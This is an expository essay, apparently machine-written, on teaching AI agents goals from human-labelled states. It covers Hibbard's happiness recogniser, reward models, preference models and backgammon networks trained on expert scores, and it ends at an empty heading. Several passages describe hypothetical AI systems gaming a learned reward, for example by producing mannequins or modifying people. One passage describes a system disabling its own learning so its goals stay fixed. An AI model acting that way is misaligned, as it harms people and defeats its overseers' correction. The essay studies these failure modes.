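# Specifying an AI agent's goal from human-labelled examples of desirable states

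## The idea of teaching a goal by labelling states

Learning a goal from labelled examples is a way to tell an AI agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) what to achieve when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. People label which situations in a set are good. A computer fits a statistical model to the labels, so that the model gives high scores to situations like the ones people approved of. The agent then looks for actions that lead to high scores.

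Labelling examples of a goal can be easier than writing a rule for it. Most people can tell from a photograph whether a kitchen table is tidy, but it is hard to write a rule that makes the same judgment. "No objects on the table" would have a robot take away the fruit bowl, and a list of permitted objects would allow a fruit bowl lying on its side. Fixing the rule for one case reveals another that it gets wrong. Marking two thousand photographs "tidy" or "not tidy" is dull work, but almost anyone can do it.

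### States, rewards and models

A *state* is the full condition of the world, or of a game, at one moment. In chess, it consists of the positions of the pieces and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is, and both players know all of it. The table-clearing robot's state includes every object in the kitchen, even things it can't see, like a crack on the underside of a plate. The robot receives only an *observation*, which is a camera image and perhaps readings from the sensors in its gripper, and has to work out the rest. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes this as an update rule, by which the agent combines its previous picture of the situation, its last action and the new observation into a new picture. A *world model* is the agent's internal model of what lies behind its observations and how that changes. The agent can use it to predict what an action would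 do.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and the *reward* is a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward is easy to write down for chess. Van Roy assigns 1 to each winning state, −1 to each losing state and 0 to every other. The *value function* estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. Capturing the opponent's queen earns a reward of 0, but the resulting state usually has a high value because a win is now more likely. Kitchens have no such scoring rule, and Van Roy points out that a complex environment may have infinitely many states, so nobody could assign rewards to them one at a time.

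Supervised learning is the standard way to use a limited number of human judgements to score any other state. Each training example pairs an input, here a state or an observation, with a *label*, which is a person's recorded judgement of it. Photographs marked "tidy" are success examples and the others are negative examples. The model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The training procedure feeds it a photograph, compares the output with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many times. A model that outputs the probability that a state or observation achieves the goal is a *goal classifier*. After training, developers test the model on labelled photographs that they kept out of the training data. A good result is evidence that the model agrees with people on photographs of the same kind, but it does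 not guarantee agreement on other kinds.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. It typically maximises a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Much of the difficulty lies in credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a much later result. When the reward comes from a learned model instead of the rules of a game, that model is called a *reward model*, and a goal classifier is one kind. The agent searches for whatever states the classifier scores highest, so the classifier may have to score states that nobody ever photographed.

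### A recogniser of human happiness

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed giving very powerful machines their goals this way in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He began from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he wanted machines to learn their values instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on those predictions.

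Hibbard himself recognised that if a machine maximised average happiness as a single number, its behaviour might be reinforced when unhappy people died. He preferred to model the machine on a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in a May 2003 mailing-list exchange that a euphoria drug would satisfy the recogniser, and so would enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. The design would appear to work until the machine had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, preserves the exchange.

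Soares (2015) explains the reasoning behind the mannequins in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares places possible outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem to be showing happiness, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. So far in history, nearly all such objects have been people, roughly two metres tall. But the recogniser's score depends only on the count. The count is highest when the objects are very small, and the smallest object that can imitate a smile has little moral worth. So the best-scoring outcome is a *false positive*, a state that the model scores as good although the people who gave the labels would not want it. Soares doubted that patches would help. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can still maximise the count by drugging them, and if the designers forbid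 drugs, it can do so by manipulating the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

In 2003 Hibbard answered that intelligence would prevent this. An intelligent mind, he wrote, develops a model of the world that connects happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. By 2006 Yudkowsky's example had changed from mannequins to molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, found that reaction quite reasonable, and argued that an intelligent machine would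 know that its own reasoning can fail and could hardly dismiss its programmers' protests.

The charge of contradiction does not hold up, at least against the 2001 design. That design has two learned models, a recogniser that is fixed early and issues the reward, and a world model that keeps improving. The world model may distinguish a person from a mannequin while the recogniser still scores both as happy, because nothing in the design passes the world model's knowledge to the recogniser. Similarly, the machine can predict and understand the programmers' protests, but they affect its choices only if its goal gives them weight. Soares gives the example of humans, who understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. Hibbard's love for his wife did grow from simple sounds into something about her, but somebody would have to work out how to build a machine in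 which that happens.

Hibbard (2006) made a better argument in a message that June. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers that are more accurate than any human and that smiley faces will not fool. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is trivial and that the difficulty lies in deciding which one counts as a positive case. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. The machine is later shown a molecular smiley face. A concept of "smile" that includes it and one that excludes it both fit every label.

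Yudkowsky calculated how many concepts are possible for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of dividing those images into positive and negative is a possible concept, and there are 2^(2^65,536) of them. People could never produce enough labels to narrow these down to one, so the choice among the remaining concepts depends on inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to settle on some generalisations over others.

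The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. It applies to cats as much as to smiles, and neural networks learn to recognise cats from far fewer than 2 to the power 65,536 photographs. Their inductive bias for cats is evidently close enough to ours. So although labels alone never determine a concept, a learner with a suitable bias may still learn the right one, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does for a given goal. It is harder to answer the narrower objection that the labellers had no reason to include a mannequin in their examples, and the search for the highest score may lead straight to one.

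Hibbard did give up his 2001 proposal, because heIdentified a different problem from the mannequins. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that the machine would modify human beings so that it could satisfy them more easily. Soares mistakenly cites this note in a footnote as acknowledging "this flaw", meaning the imitations. Hibbard still rejects the smiley-face argument, and calls it moot now that he has admitted the true error. That error is arguably worse, because a more accurate recogniser would help against mannequins but not against the modification of people, who really would be satisfied.

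Hibbard's replacement, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, still uses people's ratings of outcomes, but takes them from simulated people. It has two systems. The first only observes, and computes the most probable model of the world from its observations, including a model of each person. The second acts in the world, and it rates a possible future by having the modelled people explore that future and give it a number between 0 and 1. Write h for what happens to a person in that future, u₁ for the values the person would hold by then, and u₀ for the values the person holds when the second system starts. If the system maximises u₁(h), it can raise the rating by changing the person. If it maximises u₀(h), it can't do this, because no later action can alter u₀. Hibbard then averages over everybody, after a transformation that gives extra weight to raising the lowest ratings, which partly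 addresses his earlier worry about unhappy people. The scheme still rests on human judgements of states, so it depends on how faithfully the models simulate those judgements.

### From happy faces to outcomes in general

Soares treats Hibbard's recogniser as one instance of a broader approach he calls *inductive value learning*, in which a system learns what to value by generalising from labelled training data. He compares this to image recognition, where writing a formal test for a cat in a video by hand is close to impossible, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats. Perhaps goals could be specified in the same indirect way, by training a system to classify outcomes.

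Soares asks what an outcome is and what format the data set would take. A cat recogniser needs only a picture as input, which is a grid of numbers, but it is much less clear how a file would represent a cancer cured without harm to the patient. Soares imagines a system that builds a causal model of the world, uses it to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes and takes the action whose outcome rates highest. The labels then have to change how the system rates outcomes inside its world model. He rejects the simpler approach of attaching rewards to observations, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it gained control over the channel that delivers the reward. The goal therefore has to be an *environmental goal*, one about the world itself rather than what the sensors report.

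Such a system can fail even if its first ratings are sensible. The world model may change its basic units, say from atoms to protons and neutrons, so that the labels no longer refer to anything in it. The training set may omit a distinction that the labellers thought too obvious to mention. Soares also describes how the system might stop itself from learning further. Suppose it currently gives high ratings to animatronic faces, and predicts that more labels would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer of them. Removing its learning mechanism may then be its highest-rated action. He knew of no complete proposal for preventing this.

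Researchers could instead try to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes two obstacles to this. Many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour, and people never get the chance to show how they feel about many of the outcomes they care about. Labels help with the second obstacle because a person can judge a picture or description of something she could never bring about, although she is then judging the picture or description rather than the outcome itself.

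By 2018 the approach had become a research programme at DeepMind, the AI laboratory. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve, which is done by the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, which is done by reinforcement learning. The user gives feedback while the agent is training, and Leike and colleagues list examples of goal states as one of several kinds of feedback. They assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do tasks that people cannot do themselves. To show that a correct reward function exists, Leike and colleagues imagine one that rewards the agent only while its whole history of actions and observations is acceptable.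 This is a fair proof of existence, but it gives no method for finding the function from a finite number of judgements, and they say plainly that success is not guaranteed.

"Sufficiently high accuracy" also doesn't specify which states the model has to be accurate about. Developers can measure how often the model agrees with people on labelled states. But the agent will also act on the model's scores for unlabelled states, and will favour the states with the highest scores. When does agreement with people on labelled states make a model a sound target for an agent?

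## Turning labels into a reward or a value function

Whether to treat labels as a reward or a value function depends partly on what the labellers meant. Someone who labels a photograph of a kitchen as good may mean that the table is tidy, or that the robot is well on its way to tidying it. The same few formulas turn both kinds of label into a score, so developers can easily mistake one for the other, and an agent that uses the score in the wrong way may never finish the job.

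### Marks, scores and comparisons

The simplest label is a mark y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. A network takes in the state s and produces a number f(s), and the *logistic function* squeezes that number into a probability, p(success | s) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(s))). Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*. With p for the model's probability, the loss on one example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

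For a photograph marked good, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so it is largest when the model gives a high probability to the wrong label.

The agent also needs a reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot to shelve books and drape cloth from camera images, and used the logarithm of the classifier's output:

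r(s) = log p(success | s)

The reward is 0 where the classifier is certain of success and negative everywhere else. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives it some guidance before its first success. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training real robots that includes the same formula. Users can mark negative examples by hand or have the software treat the states the policy visits as negatives.

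The logarithm has a less obvious consequence. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so an agent that adds up these rewards favours courses of action on which the goal holds at every step. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, consider this right for balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing. But most errands only need to succeed once. For those, Fu and colleagues derive a different rule, which scores an action by

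log[p + (1 − p) × P(later)]

where p is the probability that the goal is met now and P(later) is the expected probability of meeting it in the remaining steps. The choice matters. Take one path on which the probabilities at three successive steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another on which they are 0.5 each time. The chance of success at every step is 0.009 on the first path and 0.125 on the second. The chance of at least one success is 0.919 and 0.875. The two rules pick different paths from the same classifier.

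A person can give a graded score, such as 7 out of 10, instead of a mark. The model is then trained by *regression*, which reduces the squared difference between the person's score and the model's prediction. In *TAMER*, a person watches an agent and rates its behaviour as it acts. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) gives its loss as u(t)[R − R̂(s, a)]², where R is the person's rating, R̂(s, a) is the predicted rating of action a in state s, and u(t) is a weight that spreads the rating over recent moments, because people take time to react. Squared error does not correct for differences in how labellers use the scale, such as one person giving a 7 where another would give a 5.

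Comparisons avoid that problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. The model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

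P(1 over 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A lead of 1 in the totals predicts a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 predicts 95 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts who will win. Training again minimises cross-entropy, now between the predicted and actual preferences. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this type of model the canonical reward model, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still starts from it as the standard framework.

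Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than give them numerical scores. Singh and colleagues argue that this isn't so early in training, when every clip may be equally bad. They also note that their robot needed 50 to 75 labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues used about a thousand comparisons even in simulation. The tasks were different, though, so these counts don't show which kind of label requires less human effort.

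Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding 5 to the score of every moment changes none of the model's predictions. The shift is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, but an agent that can end the episode will keep going if each step brings a positive reward and stop if each step brings a negative one. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suspect that this is one reason researchers so often force all episodes to the same length. They instead let clips continue past the end of the task and give every later step a reward of 0, which provides a reference point for the other scores.

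### Is the goal met, or does it look close?

Whether the labels give a reward or a value function depends on what the labeller is judging, which none of these formulas specifies. If the labeller judges whether a state meets the goal, the labels give a reward, and the agent has to work out how to reach the rewarding states. If the labeller judges how promising a state is, the labels give a value function, because the labeller has already considered what could follow from that state.

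An agent moves one square at a time along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D. D is the goal, and the episode ends there. A person labelling goal states marks D good and the other squares bad. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering D, and the discount γ is 0.9. C is one move from the reward, so its value is 1. Each extra move multiplies the value by 0.9, so B has a value of 0.9 and A has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These values follow the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of a state is the largest sum, over the available moves, of the next reward and γ times the value of the next state.

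| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal label | bad | bad | bad | good |
| Value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | episode over |
| Promise scores with one mistake | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose instead that the person scores how promising each state is. If the scores match the values, and D gets a 1, the agent needs no planning. It steps to whichever neighbour has the higher score until it reaches D (at C, it compares B's 0.9 with D's 1 and enters D). But suppose the person scores C at 0.5 by mistake, perhaps because it looks like a dead end. At B, the agent compares A's 0.81 with C's 0.5 and turns back to A. From A it can only return to B, so it moves between the two forever.

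The agent that plans from the goal label never receives the 0.5. At B it calculates that moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so it goes to C and then to D.

This does not make goal labels safe. If the person had marked A as good by mistake, the planning agent at B would have gone straight there. Planning also requires the agent to know what its moves do, which is easy in a corridor but hard in a kitchen. The goal question has the advantage that people can often answer it by looking at the state, whereas a state's promise depends on what happens next, and therefore on how capable the agent is. A chess beginner can learn to recognise checkmate in an afternoon but will be very bad at judging who stands better on move 20. Experts can judge such positions, and labels of this kind, such as human-scored backgammon moves, save a program a great deal of search.

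The worst case is to collect one kind of label and use it as the other. Suppose the person scores the promise of every square correctly, with 1 for both C and D, and a developer uses those scores as rewards for entering each square. At C, stepping into D earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back to B earns 0.9 and returning to C earns 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving back and forth is worth (0.9 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, so the agent never enters the goal even though every label was correct.

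People may not answer the question that developers ask them. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, describe three things a trainer's feedback can mean: how desirable the immediate result is, whether the action was the one the trainer had in mind, or whether it was better than the agent's recent behaviour. They cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give the first kind, which is the one that matches an ordinary reward. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that TAMER assumes the trainer has already considered the long term, so the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating and does no planning. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant that treats the same ratings as rewards and learns a value function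 from them. The two methods are equivalent when the discount factor is 0, but with a higher discount factor, long-term consequences are counted twice if the trainer has already considered them.

Comparisons have the same ambiguity. The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by Knox and others, proposes that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible course. Knox and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with two short clips, each with a total reward of −2, from a task in which every step gives a reward of −1. In the first clip the agent takes the best route and has a regret of 0, while in the second it has a regret of 4. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip,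 but most viewers would surely prefer the first. The 2022 paper found that regret accounted better for real people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

If people do judge by regret, the model learns the *advantage* of each action, which is the action's value minus the value of the best one available. In the corridor, moving right from B has an advantage of 0, and moving left has one of 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Knox and colleagues prove that exact advantages can serve as rewards without changing which policies are best. The best action always gets a reward of 0 and other actions get less, so no loop can gain reward. A learned approximation may be above 0 for some actions, and a loop can then gain reward,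 as it did between B and C.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned score against one that treated the scores as rewards to accumulate. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the episode. The experiment shows clearly how the mistake causes harm, but tiny grids and artificial preferences are weak evidence of how often that happens elsewhere. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is usually not ruinous.

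Developers can also obtain a value function without asking anyone to predict how an attempt will end. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and the computer uses that label to calculate values for the earlier moments. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) assigns every moment of a successful robot run a target that shrinks with its distance from the end, as in the corridor. With the discount of 0.99 used there, a moment 100 steps before success gets a target of about 0.37. A robot model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large negative value for failed attempts.

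*Bootstrapping*, the alternative to waiting for the complete run, trains the model's estimate for one moment towards its own estimate for the next. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves that, in the ideal case, this carries a single success mark at the end of a run back to every earlier moment without distorting the probability of success. All these values depend on the policy that made the attempts, so a good position will look unpromising if the robot was clumsy.

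### Learning from success examples alone

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes *recursive classification of examples*, a method that learns a value function directly, without negative marks or a separate reward model. The user supplies only examples of success, such as observations of an open drawer, and doesn't have to know how the robot could open it. The method learns from these examples and from the agent's record of its own *transitions*, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.

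The method measures future success with F(s, a), the probability that the task is solved at a randomly chosen future moment if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The moment is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, so nearer moments are more likely.

Eysenbach and colleagues then train a classifier C(s, a) to distinguish state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random. They weight the two groups so that C/(1 − C) equals F for a perfect classifier. Such a classifier therefore outputs at most 0.5, and it outputs 0.5 only when success is certain.

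Nobody has a collection of pairs that lead to success, however. The user's examples show only how things look at the end. The way round this is that future success can be split into success now and success later:

F(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ E[F(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and E is an average over what might happen. Substituting the classifier for F gives the recursion:

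C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ E[C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′))]

This has the form of a Bellman equation, with (1 − γ) p(success | s) in place of the reward. The success examples supply the first term, and the classifier's own output at the next state supplies the second.

Each success example gets a training target of 1 and a weight of 1 − γ. For each recorded transition, the program computes w = C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′)) at the next state and trains C(s, a) towards γw/(1 + γw), with a weight of 1 + γw. The loss is cross-entropy for both the examples and the transitions. The program then adjusts the policy towards actions that the classifier scores more highly, collects new transitions and repeats.

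In the corridor, suppose the agent stays at D once it arrives, and D is the only success example. With γ at 0.9 and a policy of always moving right, F is 1 at D, 0.9 at C, 0.81 at B and 0.729 at A. For the move from B to C, w is 0.9, so the target is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. The ideal classifier gives C about 0.47 and A about 0.42. It correctly ranks the squares by how close they are to D, even though the user labelled only D.

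Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges in a world small enough for the program to store a separate number for every state and action. They also prove that it is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward (1 − γ) p(success | s), though nobody has to fit a model to that reward.

Success examples alone cannot determine p(success | s), because they don't show how often the user was in each state without succeeding. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. The robot would conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, because their basic method wrongly assumes that the user visited each state about as often as it occurs in the robot's data. They also analyse a cautious version that assumes the least favourable visiting pattern, and the resulting policy tries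 to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest. In a small navigation test with two clusters of success examples, the basic method went to the nearer cluster, but it visited both when it repeatedly collected new data with its current policy.

The main experiments used seven simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer, closing a box and hammering a nail, with 200 success examples for each. The method outperformed every competing method on all seven. Most of the competing methods first learned a reward from the examples and then optimised it, and none of them made any progress on hammering or on moving an object between bins. About 20 examples were enough for pushing an object, and one was enough for opening the drawer. In a task with camera images, the agent succeeded in reaching objects whose size changed from one episode to the next, even though this meant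 it could never reproduce an example exactly.

These are strong results for the algorithm, but they provide little evidence about human labelling. For the five robot-arm tasks, a script placed the objects in their finished positions, and for the door and the hammer, the examples came from the last moments of recorded demonstrations. The method also failed on camera-image versions of the seven tasks, as did the competing methods. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the classifier's outputs are poorly calibrated. An agent can still choose well if the outputs are in the right order, but an output of 0.4 is not a reliable estimate of its chance of success.

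### From a score to an action

An agent with a reward model can use ordinary reinforcement learning. SERL, for example, learns Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Training lowers the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward and the second term is the discounted estimate for the next step. In the corridor, the reward at D first raises the estimate for moving right from C, then from B, then from A. The agent doesn't need to predict future states, but it may need many attempts.

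With a value function, the agent can instead compare the states that its next action might produce. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests this on tasks in a text environment, defining value as the probability of eventual success. The agent proposes four actions and takes the one whose next state has the highest value. The next states are predicted by a world model in some trials and supplied by the environment itself in others, so the experimenters can separate prediction errors from valuation errors.

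An agent that can predict several moves ahead can search through them and apply the scores only where its search stops. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) does this for robots. It builds a tree of possible continuations and scores each point by the probability of reaching a goal state before a failure state. It learns this probability from both successful and failed runs.

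Searching ahead also prevents the mistake in the corridor. Suppose the agent is back at B, with the faulty score of 0.5 on C, and looks two moves ahead. Moving right twice ends at D, which scores 1, and every other pair of moves ends back at B, which scores 0.9. The agent moves right through C because the search uses only the scores of the squares where it stops. A wrong score on one of those squares would still mislead the agent, so how much labelling error a program can tolerate depends on how far ahead it searches.

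## Board-game programs trained on human-scored positions

A backgammon program can't search far ahead, so scoring a position wrongly often leads directly to a wrong move. Two players roll dice to race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 locations. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so each further move of search multiplies the number of continuations by about 400. People and programs therefore looked only a move or two ahead and relied on judging the position. For this reason, Tesauro and Sejnowski chose backgammon in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989) to test whether a neural network could learn judgement from an expert's labels.

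A player who lands on a lone enemy man *hits* it and sends it back to the start. Two or more men on a location *hold* it, meaning the opponent can't land there, and a row of held locations forms a blockade. Good players weigh all this at a glance, but an expert could label only a few thousand of the roughly 10^20 possible positions.

### Scoring the moves

A separate program took the position and the roll and listed every legal move, so the network did not have to learn the rules. The network scored each move, and the system played the one with the highest score. Tesauro and Sejnowski expected that teaching a network which moves are legal would be extremely difficult, because networks tend to find approximate solutions and a move is either legal or illegal.

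People find it very hard to give a backgammon position an absolute score, such as the payoff a player could expect from it. So the network instead received the positions before and after a move, and learned how strong the move was compared with the alternatives. The labels rated how promising a move was, rather than whether it achieved a goal.

The expert, a strong player named Gerald Tesauro, scored moves in 3,202 positions, from −100 for the worst possible move to +100 for the best. About 1,250 of the positions came from textbooks, 1,000 from games in which he played both sides, and 150 were his own constructions. He chose the other 800 from the network's games against him or itself, picking positions it had played badly. In one sample position, a roll of 6 and 5 allows seven moves. He scored one as the best possible, one as fairly strong and one as a horrible blunder, and left the other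 four unscored.

Most moves in the database had no score, because nobody can comment on every legal move. Training only on the scored moves would have taught the network to score everything highly, since experts rarely discuss moves that are too bad to consider. Tesauro and Sejnowski describe how they handled the unscored moves in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, a shorter account of the same work. The training program skipped an unscored move 75 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent of the time if the roll was a double. Otherwise it gave the move a random score between −65 and +35. The average is negative, at −15, because they reasoned that a move the expert had ignored was probably bad.

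Training on random scores for moves that no expert had scored helped a great deal. During play the network has to score every legal move, including kinds that experts never scored, and the system plays the one with the highest score, so a single strange move with an inflated score can ruin a turn. The random scores probably helped by keeping the scores of such moves down. Tesauro and Sejnowski give a more general reason, which is that the network would otherwise never have seen some types of move.

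The network had 459 input units, each of which received one number. Most of these numbers described how many men stood on each location and how the move changed that. The rest included eight features that a program calculated in advance, such as the probability that the opponent could hit an exposed man and the strength of a blockade. Between its input and output, the network had one or two layers of *hidden units*, which let it combine the inputs in more complicated ways than adding them up.

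The best network won 59 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program of intermediate strength. The experiment covered only positions in which the sides could still hit or block each other, so once a game became a plain race, Gammontool's scoring function chose the moves for both sides. Tesauro and Sejnowski also trained networks with something left out, and tested them all on 1,000 new positions from Tesauro's games against Gammontool.

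| Network | Chose the expert's move | Beat Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 54.0% | 59% |
| Half the training positions | 51.8% | 58% |
| No hidden units | 48.5% | 50% |
| No random scores or other training noise | 49.9% | 45% |
| No hand-made features | 48.8% | 41% |

Each win rate is uncertain by 2 to 5 percentage points. The networks also differed somewhat in size, but size alone changed the win rate by only 1 to 3 points. The fourth network lacked every source of randomness in the training. When Tesauro and Sejnowski removed only the random scores, the win rate fell by 7 or 8 points.

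The middle column shows the risk of judging a model by how often it agrees with people on new examples. The network without hidden units and the network without hand-made features agreed with the expert about equally often, yet one won half its games and the other won 41 per cent. The agreement rate counts every departure from the expert's choice equally, whether the move was nearly as good as his or lost the game.

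The last row shows that the network's skill didn't come from the labels alone. To work out the probability of a hit, a network has to combine information from most of the board, and Tesauro and Sejnowski thought it might need an impossibly large number of examples to learn this. With that probability supplied as a feature, the network once found a move that neither of them had thought of and that they judged the best by far. It left two pieces exposed where the same dice number would hit either, a known expert trick for reducing risk. They suspected that the network was simply keeping the total risk low. They had also written that a network trained this way can't surpass its teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance, but this move is at least a small exception.

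### Correct labels and bad moves

An early version of the network often piled men onto one location, White's "5 point", when it should have used them to secure others. The fault lay in an input unit, not in the labels. The unit switched on whenever a move changed the number of men on a location and left at least two there. It therefore switched on when a player brought up a second man to gain control of the location, which is usually excellent on the 5 point, and also when a player added a fourth man to three already there, which is usually a waste. Training gave the unit a large positive weight because of the first kind of move, so the second kind received the same credit. Tesauro and Sejnowski gave the two concepts separate units, and the piling stopped.

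Another mistake took more labels to correct. In this position, White is far behind in the race and can either hit a lone enemy man or secure one more location near home. Hitting is right, because White probably won't get another chance and will lose a plain race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit 0.95 and the other move 0.98. Adding this position to the training set, with a large negative score for the wrong move, had no effect because the set contained too many similar moves that deserved their high scores. The network learned to hit only after Tesauro and Sejnowski constructed about 20 examples of the same choice.

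They concluded that somebody has to design the training set, because the choice between a hit and a very good quiet move comes up so rarely in ordinary games that a random collection of positions would hardly contain it. The table partly supports this, since halving the number of positions made no measurable difference to the win rate. But the conclusion is awkward for anyone who hopes that labelling will save work, because whoever designs the set must already know where the network will go wrong.

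Tesauro then played a 20-game match against one of the latest networks and lost 11 to 9, but his analysis of the moves suggested that the score overstated the network's strength. The network made no serious mistake in 11 games and won 6 of them. In each of the other 9, it made at least one blunder comparable to losing a piece for nothing in chess, but it still won 5 of them through lucky dice rolls. Tesauro thought one or two wins in those 9 games would have been normal. That would have given the network seven or eight wins in 20, so Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would win 35 to 40 per cent of its games against an expert.

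Some blunders occurred because the training set had few positions in which a player takes men off the board while enemy men are still in the way. Others came from overapplying rules that are usually right. The training set had many positions in which escaping from a blockade was too dangerous or impossible, so the network stayed put even when it should have run.

Tesauro and Sejnowski judged the network very good in typical positions, but wrote that its worst-case performance "leaves a great deal to be desired". The worst case matters because a player has to get through a whole game without a serious mistake. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, or about 27 for each side. A network that avoids blunders on 98 per cent of its moves will still blunder in about 42 per cent of its games, since 0.98 to the power of 27 is about 0.58. A test that averages over positions makes such a network look almost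 perfect. Tesauro and Sejnowski expected more hand-made examples to fix many of the obvious blunders, but thought subtle errors of timing would need either an intractable number of examples or a different training method.

### Recording choices instead of scores

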